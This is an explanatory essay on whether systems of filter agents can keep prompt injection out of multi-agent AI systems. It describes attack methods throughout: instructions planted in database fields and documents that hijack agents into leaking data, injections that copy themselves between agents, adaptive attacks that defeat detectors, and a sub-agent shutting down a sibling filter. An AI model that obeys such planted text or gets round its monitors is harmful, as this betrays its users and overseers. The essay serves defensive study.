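# Can systems of many AI agents keep prompt injection out as models grow more capable?

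## Prompt injection and the case for defending against it with many agents

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. A third party places text where the model will read it, such as a web page, an email or a database record, and the model follows the instructions in that text although neither its user nor its operator gave them. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a mail account or a command line. An attacker who hijacks an agent can make it send messages, delete data or make payments, not just write something false. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications in August 2026, for the third year running. It ranked first despite a relatively low number of recorded incidents, according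 to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

One proposed defence is to add other agents to protect the working agent. Some read incoming material before the working agent does, others check its actions before they take effect, and any of them can trigger a stop. Whether this can keep injections out depends first on why injections work.

### One stream of text

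A language model reads text as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts what comes next. When an agent starts a task, the software around it writes the operator's standing instructions into that sequence, followed by the user's request. Each time the agent calls a tool, the software appends the result, such as an email or rows of data. The model's next output, whether a sentence or another tool call, depends on everything in the sequence so far. Nothing in this process reserves one part of the sequence for commands and another for data.

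Developers tag each stretch of text a model reads as coming from the system, the user, the model itself or a tool. They train the model to give these roles different authority, so that it uses tool results as information but doesn't follow instructions in them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model's internal activations reflect these tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations which tag surrounded a passage. Because only the tags differed, the probe could learn only their effect. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in which all the text, including the model's own reasoning, was inside user tags. The probe still gave the reasoning passages an 85 percent probability of being reasoning and a 2 percent probability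 of being user text, which showed that the style of the passages had more influence than their tags.

That conversation ran on one small model, gpt-oss-20b, but other models showed the same pattern, and it matters for real attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the probe measured the least confusion about the source of the text to 70 percent where it measured the most. An agent can therefore treat a planted paragraph as a user's request if it is written like one.

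In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), on the blog Schneier on Security, the security specialist Bruce Schneier compared prompt injection to a flaw in the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices. Telephone engineers fixed the flaw by moving the signals to a separate channel. Schneier doubts that the same fix can work for language models, because their usefulness depends on data changing what they do. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C contrasts prompt injection with attacks on databases, where programmers can guarantee that text typed into a form never runs as a command. A language model only predicts the next token, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely.

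### Who the attacker is

The threat to agents comes mainly from indirect injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) defines this as injection in which the instructions sit inside emails, web pages or other content that the agent retrieves during normal operation. David C gives the example of a job applicant who never uses a recruiter's screening system directly but hides text in a CV so that the system approves it. In direct injection, the attacker types into the application's own input, as when a visitor to a company's support chatbot tries to override the company's instructions.

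Jailbreaking is a different problem from prompt injection, because the user is the attacker and tries to get around the safeguards that the model's maker trained into it. In the Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two because their threat models differ, although some techniques work for both. Ye and colleagues, however, count a jailbreak as prompt injection when it imitates a more privileged role.

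This distinction matters for filters because a jailbreak usually asks for something harmful, which a filter can look for. An injected instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding a file, that is wrong only because the wrong person asked for it. Kurakin and colleagues built their test around ordinary requests like these. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent record a set of vital signs in a health app. The attacker's request is harmless, so a model that refuses it has recognised that the instruction lacks authority, rather than just matching it to a known danger.

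### An orchestrator, a database agent and an email agent

Suppose the manager of an online shop asks an AI system to email every customer whose order is late. The request goes to an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task into parts and assigns them to sub-agents. In this system, a database agent can query the order records, and an email agent can send mail from the shop's account. Normally, the database agent returns names and delivery dates, and the orchestrator passes them to the email agent with a draft.

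Now suppose a customer has written instructions into the delivery-notes field of an order. If the database agent reads that field and treats the text as part of its task, it may fetch the full customer list and report to the orchestrator that the list must be sent to a certain address. Because the report comes from its own sub-agent, the orchestrator may pass the instruction on to the email agent, which receives it from its usual source. The customer has then changed the system's control flow, that is, which tools the agents call and in what order, without access to any of them.

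Something similar has happened to a commercial product. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, researchers at the security company Noma disclosed an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce in September 2025. They put instructions in the description field of a web enquiry form, and the entry was stored in the customer database. When an employee later asked the agent to process the entry, it answered the employee's query and also sent customer data to an outside server. The server's domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted domains, but its registration had lapsed and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars.

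Agents can also work as peers. Kilo, a company that offers a tool for running such groups, describes the older arrangement as a parent agent whose sub-agents work in isolation and report back. It describes the newer one as a group chat in which all agents read what the others have found. Here, "agent swarm" means several agents working together on one goal in either arrangement.

### Four premises

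A defended version of the shop's system would include filter agents, models whose only job is to judge whether an input, output or action should go through. One might scan the order records before the database agent reads them. Another might compare each outgoing email with what the manager asked for. The system would also have a kill switch, which blocks an action, isolates an agent or halts the whole run once a check finds something malicious. The argument for this design has four premises.

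**Judging a request is easier than carrying it out safely.** The email agent must pursue a long task while reading whatever text it encounters, whereas a filter answers one question about one message. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working example in the company's coding agent, though Anthropic sells the product and so has an interest in the result. The action checker in auto mode receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool calls. The designers removed tool results, where planted text would arrive, and the agent's own explanations, which might persuade the checker to approve a bad action. In the shop, such a checker would receive a request to write to late customers and a command to send out the entire customer list. It could block the command without detecting the injection.

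The same checker let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger correctly but misjudged whether the user had consented. These actions came from overeagerness and involved no attacker, but an injection that stays close to a vague request would be hard to judge for the same reason. Removing tool results also deprives the checker of provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and whether that source is trusted, so it cannot tell a job number the agent looked up from one the agent made up.

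**Several checkers will not all fail on the same attack.** Dobromirovic, a threat-intelligence specialist, makes this case in a conference talk about an open-source design. Its five agents each inspect every prompt and response for a different kind of attack. The talk compares single filters with the single antivirus products that used to miss new malware. The idea has a longer history in engineering. In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, Simon Willison (2025) mostly agreed with The Economist that people who build on language models should think about tolerances and redundancy, as Victorian engineers did when they were unsure of their materials.

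Adding filters helps only to the extent that they fail independently. Two filters that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are independent, but still one in ten if the same attacks fool both. Two copies of one model reading the same message are unlikely to fail independently. Anthropic tries to make failures more independent by giving its two layers different inputs. One scans tool results for signs of injection, and the other never receives those results. To succeed, an attack must get past the scan, hijack the agent and still produce an action that looks like what the user wanted. The design is sensible, but in describing it Anthropic argues that the layers compound without reporting how often one attack defeats both.

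**Software can stop an attack before it does harm.** Agents act through separate tool calls, and software can hold each call until a check finishes. In the shop, the customer list leaks only when the email agent sends it, so blocking that call prevents the leak even if the database agent has already obeyed the attacker. Claude Code's checker decides whether to allow an action before it runs. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the model and escalates to a human, or ends the process if no human is present.

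This works less well when no single step looks harmful. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals. Each step is routine administration, but together they amount to ransomware. Every check also blocks some harmless requests or actions (false positives). The fast first stage of Anthropic's checker blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. Adding a slower second stage cut that to 0.4 percent but raised the share of simulated data thefts that got through from 1.8 to 5.7 percent.

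**The checkers improve as models improve.** A filter agent is itself a language model, so its operator can replace it with a better one. Anthropic expects auto mode to become safer as its models' judgement improves. But attackers can use better models too. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, every target model resisted the strongest attacking model in fewer scenarios than it resisted the weakest. Those targets were working models with no filters around them, so the result does not refute the premise, but the premise has to be that checkers improve at least as fast as attacks.

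### Who makes the argument, and who doubts it

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* that agents with specialised roles close gaps that a single defence leaves open. They built one pipeline in which a coordinator screens each query before the model receives it, and another in which a guard checks the answer afterwards. They tested 55 different attacks on two older models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B. Without a defence, 20 to 30 percent of attempts succeeded, and none succeeded with one.

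The result gives less support to using many agents than it seems to. A simple rule-based filter, with patterns drawn from the paper's own collection of attacks, also stopped every attack, so the test cannot show that several agents are better than one filter. The attacks came mostly as user queries, and the paper lists indirect injection and attackers who adapt to the defence as open problems.

Security vendors, which have products to sell, make a broader claim. In *Three years later*, Zabihi (2025), chief executive of Superagent, which offers guard models, writes that "AI can now defend AI". Zabihi grants that Willison was mostly right in 2022 to object to using more AI against prompt injection, because the filters then were crude classifiers or general models that fell to the same tricks as their targets. Zabihi argues that vendors now train small models solely for defence, retrain them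 as new attacks appear and adapt them to each customer's traffic. Zabihi concedes that such systems will never be completely secure, but compares them with ordinary software security, which is also imperfect. Lakera, another vendor, argues that fixed patterns and filters do not generalise, since ten new injections follow each one that a developer patches. Kilo argues that defenders need agents to keep up with agents. None of the three supports the claim with a measured catch rate.

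Doubters start from the fact that a language model reads instructions and data as a single stream of text. O'Reilly's article argues that asking a second model whether an action looks dangerous brings back "the exact same vulnerability one layer down". It proposes that ordinary program code make the decision instead. Code that enforces a $50,000 limit would block a $1.2 million invoice payment, whatever persuaded the agent to propose it. The article acknowledges that some questions, such as whether an email is phishing, can't be settled by such a rule. For those, it recommends keeping the model and limiting the consequences through reversible steps and human review.

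David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the remaining risk and to give a model processing a stranger's text no more privileges than the stranger has. David C also warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and prefers suppliers who understand how their product reduces it. In March, Willison (2026) remained unconvinced by AI-based protections because they do not behave the same way every time. In August, after Anthropic published strong test results, Willison hoped that the company had solved the problem for its users and asked for more independent confirmation.

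Neither camp expects a perfect filter, and O'Reilly's article proposes keeping the filters that developers already run. The camps disagree about whether a language model's judgement may serve as the last barrier before an irreversible action.

### What the rates count

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Some authors count single attempts and others count scenarios, in each of which the attacker may try many times, and the two rates can differ widely. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For example, if each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 150 tries has about a 14 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

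For this reason Kurakin and colleagues report an attack resistance rate, the share of scenarios that the attacker fails to break within a stated number of tries. The most robust model they tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87 percent of scenarios when the attacker had 150 tries and in 66 percent when it had the full 320, so a resistance rate means little without the number of tries.

An attack's success also depends on whether it is static, meaning written in advance, or adaptive, meaning it changes in response to the defence. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which an attacking model observes the defender's replies and adjusts its approach. The attacker's success rate was 0 to 1 percent when they counted only its opening move, as a static test would. Kurakin and colleagues recount that adaptive attacks in late 2025 broke twelve published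 defences, raising success rates from nearly zero to over 90 percent.

### Three questions behind one number

Prompt injection may have a low success rate against a whole system because the model ignores the planted text, a filter catches it, or the system prevents the hijacked agent from doing damage, and each of these causes needs its own test.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts on each of three Claude models succeeded. With the safeguards off, the average success rate was 0.09 percent. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the safeguards had almost nothing to catch. The zero success rate is therefore mainly evidence about the models and the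 attacks, which the testers had tuned against an older model, rather than about the safeguards.

The effect of filtering is clearer in the same test's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded in 19.03 percent of attempts when the model ran with full access and in 5.83 percent when OpenAI's automatic reviewer checked its actions. The reviewer seems to have stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a newer version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

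Neither pair of figures measures how much harm follows when the model and the filter both fail. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that Willison welcomed in June 2026, is designed to limit that harm by restricting outgoing network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. It does not keep injections out of what the model reads. The shop could do something similar by allowing its email agent to write only to addresses in the order records. That would stop an outsider, but the attacker in this example is a customer with an address on file, so the rule would also have to limit each message to the recipient's own order.

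## Placing filter agents around a working model

A filter can only judge the text it receives. In the online shop, a filter in front of the orchestrator would read the manager's harmless request but not the delivery notes that contain the attack. A filter behind the email agent would see the outgoing customer list, but not the text that caused the leak. Designers have tried four main layouts: a coordinator that screens input, a guard that checks output, a panel of specialists that judge the same material in parallel, and a single gate repeated wherever text passes between components.

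### A coordinator in front

A coordinator reads each query before the working model does. If the coordinator classifies the query as an attack, the system returns a fixed refusal and the working model never runs. Hossain and colleagues tested this layout with 50 attack runs in their 2025 pipeline study. Ten runs succeeded with the defence off and none with it on.

That zero is a loose estimate. At the 95 percent confidence level, 50 clean runs can't rule out a true attack success rate of up to about 6 percent, even if every run was independent. The study's total of 400 runs overstates the evidence, because half had the defence switched off and another quarter tested the rule-based filter. Some of the attacks were also weak. Blunt commands to override earlier instructions mostly failed against the unprotected models, while requests to delegate a task to another agent succeeded every time.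 Hossain and colleagues write that harmless queries still went through, but they give no false positive rate.

A coordinator can stop an attack before the working model reads it. But it checks only the initial input, and an indirect injection comes in later, through a tool. To catch an injection in the delivery notes, the shop would have to run the coordinator again each time the database agent fetched a record.

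### A guard behind

A guard reads the working model's draft and then releases, edits or blocks it. In the same pipeline study, this layout cut successful attacks from 15 in 50 to none in 50. Gosmar, Dahl and Gosmar (2025), in *Prompt Injection Detection and Mitigation via AI Multi-Agent NLP Frameworks*, divided the guard's job between two Llama 3.1 agents. The first removes signs of injection from a Llama 2 model's draft and passes on the cleaned text with notes about what it found. The second enforces the operator's policy. They report a marked drop in successful injections across 500 test prompts, all static attacks that another model had written in advance.

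A guard has the advantage of being able to judge an attack by its effect. An email sending a customer list to a stranger looks wrong however the injection was worded. But checking only an agent's final answer is too late, because the agent has already sent the email. The guard has to read each tool call before the call runs, as the checker in Claude Code's auto mode does.

A guard that reads the attacker's words, or a draft they may have shaped, is open to the same kind of attack as the model it protects. In 2022 Willison pointed to an injection that addressed both the working model and the detector and told each what to report.

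### Specialists in parallel

Several agents can examine the same material at once and vote, or let any one of them raise an alarm, as in Dobromirovic's five-agent design. If a few agents are fooled, the rest are meant to outvote or overrule them.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested that hope on medical systems in which several agents discuss a case before deciding. In each patient record, they inserted one passage that argued for a wrong answer to an exam question. They counted the attack as successful when a system answered a case correctly without it but gave the attacker's answer with it. On Qwen3.8-27B, the attack succeeded in 28.7 percent of cases against a single model and 26.8 percent against MDAgents, a system that assigns harder cases to a team. On Llama-3.3-70B, it succeeded more often against MDAgents (60.9 percent) than against the single model (52.2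 percent). A second system, in which specialists talk until they agree, did somewhat better on Qwen, where the attack succeeded in 21.7 percent of cases.

Voting helped so little because every agent read the same injected passage. With Llama, most agents in a team agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five records before the attack and in almost two thirds after it. This shows that adding agents gives little protection when the same text can sway all of them. These agents were diagnosing patients, not looking for injections, so the result doesn't show that a panel of dedicated filters would fail in the same way.

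Sakib and colleagues then found a better use for the extra agents. They took records in which a system had followed the injection and asked the same model, in a separate step, whether the patient's findings supported the injected passage. It rejected the passage in 84 to 89 percent of these records. This is some of the best evidence for the premise that judging is easier than working safely, because only the question had changed.

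They built a defence on this finding. After the system makes a decision:

1. A small model labels each sentence of the record as a finding, such as a test result, or a judgement, such as a diagnosis.
2. A second agent asks whether any of the judgements supports the system's decision. If none does, the decision stands.
3. Otherwise, a third agent checks each judgement against the findings alone, without seeing the decision.
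4. The software deletes the judgements that fail, and the system decides again.

On the exam questions, this cut the attack's success rate to between 4 and 7 percent, compared with 10 to 24 percent under the best existing defence. Without the labelling step, the checker read the injected passage as part of the evidence, and the success rate of one attack, a note citing a consensus of experts, rose from 10 percent to between 33 and 40 percent.

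The defence needs evidence that the attacker hasn't touched. An injection that altered a laboratory value would get past it. The defence also discards some true information that the checker can't confirm. On the hardest questions, a truthful note raised accuracy from 37 to 83 percent, but accuracy was only 52 percent with the defence in place. In the shop, the closest thing to untouched evidence is the manager's request, which may be too vague to show whether an email is proper.

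### One gate at every hand-off

*ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the pipeline study's, puts the same check at six points in a system where a planner divides a question among three workers and a final model combines their answers. It checks the user's query, each subtask, tool results, stored memory, the workers' outputs and the combined answers.

The gate is not a language model deciding whether a request is proper. A small program turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and compares it with the vectors of 20 known attack phrases. The risk score of a text *t* is the closest match it finds:

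risk(*t*) = max cos(**e**(*s*), **e**(*b*)), over all sentences *s* in *t* and all phrases *b* on the list

Here **e** is the vector, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which measures how similar they are. The gate blocks a text that scores 0.60 or more, keeps only the first two sentences of one that scores between 0.42 and 0.60, and passes anything lower. Each check takes about five milliseconds. A separate model also scores the workers' answers for safety.

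Hossain, Nipu and colleagues ran 30 cases for each combination of attack and model, and counted an attack as successful if a harmless marker appeared in the final answer. The direct attacks put instructions in the user's query, and the reworded ones kept their meaning but avoided the listed phrases.

| Working model | Direct, no gates | Direct, with gates | Reworded, no gates | Reworded, with gates |
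|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 80% | 3% | 63% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 10% | 57% | 57% |
| GPT-5 behind Microsoft Azure's filter | 33% | 17% | 67% | 67% |

The drops on the two small open models are large and statistically significant, but the drop on GPT-5 could be due to chance. The gates barely helped against reworded attacks.

Repeating the gate added little against direct attacks. Removing the gate on the user's query raised the attack success rate back to 73 percent on Qwen and 77 percent on Llama, while removing any other gate on those models made no difference. This makes sense because a fixed list produces the same result for the same text wherever it appears. Extra gates of this kind cover more entrances, but they won't catch text that an earlier gate missed.

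The tool-result gate blocked all 30 attacks hidden in tool results on each of five working models, but it had little room to improve the result. Without any gates, those attacks succeeded only twice in 150 runs, both times on Qwen. The team traced what had stopped each attack and found that Azure's filter accounted for 54 of GPT-5's 90 safe outcomes across three kinds of tool and memory attack. A developer who moved the system to another provider would lose that protection, perhaps without noticing.

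A language model was better at recognising reworded attacks. When the team used a Claude-based classifier on the user's query instead, reworded attacks never succeeded on Qwen or Llama, but they succeeded 43 percent of the time on GPT-5. The classifier didn't read tool results, so it would have missed the delivery notes. The team didn't test a language model at every gate, which would require a model call at each hand-off.

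### What three filters are worth

Suppose a system has three filters that each miss 10 percent of attacks, and it blocks a request if any of them flags it. An attack has to get past all three. If their misses are independent, the combined miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that 5 percent of attacks beat all three filters, perhaps because they read like ordinary business text. Each filter still misses 10 percent overall, so it must miss about 5.3 percent of the other attacks. Treating those remaining misses as independent, the joint miss rate is

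0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

That is about 5 percent, or fifty times the first figure. Almost all of it comes from the shared blind spot, so adding a fourth or fifth filter with the same blind spot would barely lower it.

The filters also block some harmless material by mistake. If three filters each wrongly flag 1 percent of it, independently, and a single flag is enough to block, together they block 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent. For a shop, that would hold up about 30 of every 1,000 honest orders.

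The shop could block only when at least two of the three filters agree. False positives would then fall to about 0.03 percent, a hundredth of the previous rate. If the filters missed attacks independently, the combined miss rate would rise from 0.1 to 2.8 percent. With the 5 percent blind spot, it would rise only from 5.0 to 5.8 percent. A designer who wrongly assumes independence may therefore choose to block whenever any one filter raises an alarm, and accept a hundred times as many false positives for little extra protection.

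### Whether filters fail together

The overlap in misses matters more than the individual miss rates, but there is little direct evidence about it for filter agents. The closest large measurement is of working agents. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted injections in copies of six popular websites and tested six models on 630 combinations of task and injection each. An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked a button or link that led to the attacker's page. Success rates ranged from 13 percent on GPT-5 to 43 percent on DeepSeek-R1.

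The injections that beat GPT-5 also beat the other five models 82.5 percent of the time on average, and at least 73.8 percent of the time on each. If the models failed independently, those injections would succeed at the other models' ordinary rates, which average about 27 percent. The published figures imply that about 11 percent of the combinations beat both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, compared with the 2.6 percent expected if the two failed independently.

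Transfer was weaker in the other direction. Injections that beat DeepSeek-R1, the most vulnerable model, worked on the others only 39.1 percent of the time. Korgul and colleagues conclude that the attacks that beat the strongest model are roughly a subset of those that beat the weaker ones. If filters behave the same way, putting a weak filter behind a strong one adds little, because most injections that get past the strong one will also get past the weak one.

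A filter might make different mistakes from the models in TRAP, because those models were trying to finish a task and a filter only looks for injections. The overlap also does not prove that the models share a hidden flaw, since some injections are more effective than others. Of the 80 injections that worked against GPT-5, 77 used a button and three used a link.

A defender can't simply multiply the filters' miss rates, though, if some attacks are harder to catch than others. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites Eckhardt and Lee's older result from software engineering, that programs written independently by separate teams will still fail together if some inputs are harder than others. It also describes a measurement of seven layered defences against jailbreaks, in which failures were positively correlated in all fifteen pairs that could be compared. The correlations ran from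 0.30 to 0.75, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and more attacks beat the whole stack than multiplying the separate miss rates would predict. Almost all of the correlation disappeared when attacks of similar difficulty were compared with each other. Those were jailbreaks of a single model, and the study listed correlation among defences for agents as still unmeasured.

To measure the overlap, a tester has to collect attacks that beat one filter and run them against all the others. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) explains that attacking each filter separately isn't enough, because every filter in a deployed system sees the same prompt. Two filters might both have trouble with requests for customer data but be fooled by different wordings, in which case each could catch attacks that the other misses.

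Buying filters from several vendors may help less as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap more when the models share a developer or base architecture, and also when each model is more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes overlap more as models become more capable, and warned that this could weaken juries of models. Neither paper studied attacks, so the size of the effect on injection filters is unknown. A better filter might catch more attacks by itself but add less to a group of filters, because it would tend to miss the same attacks they do.

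Giving filters different material to read looks more promising than giving the same material to different models. The medical checker worked because it judged the injected passage against evidence from elsewhere. Anthropic keeps tool results away from its action checker for a similar reason.

### The 99 percent objection

Some security specialists reject this approach, however well the filters are arranged. Willison (2022) argued in a post, *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, that a filter that works 99 percent of the time is no good against an adversary, because attackers look for the remaining 1 percent. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once in 100 tries. A real attacker can do better by learning from failures and reusing whatever works.

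Willison bases his standard on the complete protection against database attacks that David C also describes. If a programmer makes a mistake in applying that protection, correcting the mistake restores it in full (Willison, 2025). A developer who patches a language model with another language model cannot be sure that the fix is complete.

In the 2022 post, Willison also raised the problem of false positives: a translation service that blocks anything resembling an injection can't translate an article about injections. He accepted that 95 percent protection might be enough for some applications, and suggested human approval for dangerous actions. The objection to imperfect filters is strongest where one successful attack causes serious or irreversible harm.

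The main reply is that models have improved a great deal since 2022. Zabihi makes this argument for specialised guard models, and Willison has partly accepted it for working models. In June 2026 Willison described a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules against injection. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. Willison concluded that the labs' training seems to make these attacks much harder.

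If those attempts were a fair sample of future attacks, they would imply a success rate below about 0.05 percent per attempt, far lower than the 1 percent that 99 percent protection would allow. But they may not have been a fair sample, and Willison cautioned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through. He continued to advise against systems in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. The challenge also provides no evidence about filter agents, because the assistant's own model and its instructions stopped the attacks.

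### Adaptive attacks on filters

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of published defences against attackers who adapt, is now a year old. In late 2025, its attacks broke twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

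Four of the twelve defenses were filters. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the working model, attacks found by automated search succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71 percent of the time against PIGuard. Static attacks never got past PIGuard or Model Armor, according to the chart Willison described. Many of the successful injections looked like routine company procedure and did not openly tell the model to abandon its task. A filter checking them out of context couldn't have blocked them without also blocking much harmless text.

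Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks continued to work when they combined several filters, and conclude that stacking more detectors doesn't solve the problem. They still recommend detectors as one part of a defence, because detectors are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

These results are a poor guide to the rates a current system would face. Three of the four filters were small classifiers, much weaker than current language models, and the automated attacker could see the detector's confidence score after each try, which a stranger writing in a delivery-notes field could not see. But hiding a defence's details gives only limited protection. MELON, another of the twelve, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and flags any tool call that appears in both runs. Search attacks succeeded against it 76 percent of the time without using details of how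 it worked, and 95 percent of the time when they used those details.

Later tests have been smaller. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) ran 20 adaptive inputs through a stack of 34 detectors, which caught all of them, but those inputs were short and built around one trick. The same stack caught 22 of 30 paraphrased injections inside long business documents, which are closer to what an office agent reads. The paper warns against citing the first result alone.

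Sakib and colleagues ran the most informative later test of filters around a multi-agent system. Attackers who knew the design and targeted one of its steps succeeded in 3 to 14 percent of cases with the defence and 19 to 52 percent without it. A stronger attacker read the system's answer after each attempt and rewrote the injection up to five times. Across 100 exam questions, it succeeded in 27 to 35 percent of cases with the defence and 54 to 84 percent without it, with similar results for the single model and the team. The filters blocked a large share of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but this attacker had at most five revisions. Kurakin and colleagues, whose attackers are themselves swarms of agents, allowed hundreds of tries.

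## How an injection spreads from one agent to another

Every agent that a developer adds, including a filter agent, is another model that reads what other agents have written. In the online shop, the database agent can repeat instructions from the delivery notes in its report, and the orchestrator can then repeat them in its request to the email agent. A defender therefore has to watch the text that agents exchange and store, as well as text from outside.

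### Routes through the shop

The most direct route is a message from one agent to another. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a system almost identical to the shop's. They planted instructions in a public table of employee records to try to obtain social security numbers from a private one. The database agent could open the private table only for a user with permission, so the attacker had to wait for such a user to ask an ordinary question. The database agent then followed the planted instructions and fetched the numbers, and its report led the orchestrator to have the email agent send them to the attacker. Of the five models tested, each in 3,000 runs, only Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack.

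Those models date from 2025. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured an average success rate of 12.9 percent for attacks on unprotected orchestrator systems. They also showed that agents that are each secure alone can form an insecure system.

An attack can also exploit the orchestrator's trust in status reports. Sub-agents tell the orchestrator whether a step worked, and it changes its plan when something goes wrong. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, planted false status reports in web pages. The sub-agent that read the page only passed the report on, and the orchestrator then took steps that led the system to run the attacker's code. This worked in 45 to 64 percent of attempts on average, depending on the orchestrator, while ordinary injections almost never worked on the same systems. In some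 runs, one agent refused to do something harmful and the system did it another way. The models were from 2024, but the attack still matters for filters today, because a filter that looks for commands may see only an error message.

Shared memory is a slower route. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework in which an agent can create sub-agents while it works. The sub-agents inherited their parent's memory, including any instructions an attacker had planted there. A filter agent created this way would start with the attacker's text in its memory. Cai and colleagues repeated the attacks with models from five other vendors, which suggests that the fault lies in the framework. They also showed that a sub-agent could shut down a sibling it had no authority over, so a hijacked agent might be able to switch off a filter running beside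 it. They demonstrated that these attacks are possible but did not report success rates.

Finally, agents that never exchange messages can affect each other through a tool they both use. If the shop's email agent logs customers' replies in the order database, the database agent will read them on its next task.

### Text that copies itself

This last route has worked in a deployed product, Microsoft's Copilot for Word. In En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), the researcher Håkon Måløy describes hiding instructions in a document that someone then uses as source material for a new one. Copilot altered the draft and copied the hidden instructions into it. If a colleague later uses the new document as a source, the attack can start again without the original file.

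Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. A first fix in April stopped the original attack, but Måløy soon got a different one through. Microsoft's second fix, on 14 July, upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. The next day Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, on GPT-5.6, then the newest model available. It still worked when the post appeared on 28 July. Måløy gives no success rate, so the case shows that such an attack was possible in a current product but not how often it would succeed. Copilot is also a single assistant, not a swarm. Documents carry the injection from one session to the next, so it spreads only as fast as people reuse them.

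Among agents that talk to each other, copying can be much faster. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents running on GPT-4o, which met in random pairs to talk. One agent began with instructions to pass on the attack. If *I* of *N* agents carry the instructions, and every carrier infects any uninfected partner, the expected number of new carriers in a turn is

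*I* × (*N* − *I*) / (*N* − 1)

At first the number of carriers nearly doubles each turn. Growth slows once carriers mostly meet other carriers, which produces the S-shaped logistic curve that Lee and Tiwari observed. Infecting every agent took 4.7 turns on average in a town of 10 and about 10.7 turns in a town of 50, so a town five times as large took little more than twice as long.

However, the spread depended on which memories the agents recalled. Each agent recalled only three at a time, which the software chose by recency, relevance and an importance score from a language model. The model gave the injection a score of about 2 out of 10, and the infection died out after three turns. The infection took over the towns only when the attack also got the model to score the injection 10. The experiment shows how an injection could spread among peers, but it gives little evidence of how fast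 one would spread in current systems, since these agents had no work to do except talk.

Lee and Tiwari also tested chains of agents that processed emails, web pages and documents. The attack succeeded about 20 percent less often when each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, because the injection could stop spreading if a single agent failed to pass it on. When all agents shared the full history, later ones could read the injection directly. A group of peer agents that share all their notes lacks this protection.

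Lee and Tiwari found that telling agents which messages came from other agents rather than the user barely helped by itself. When they also marked the agents' text with a special symbol, none of their attacks succeeded, but they had written those attacks by hand.

### Suspicion and cooperation

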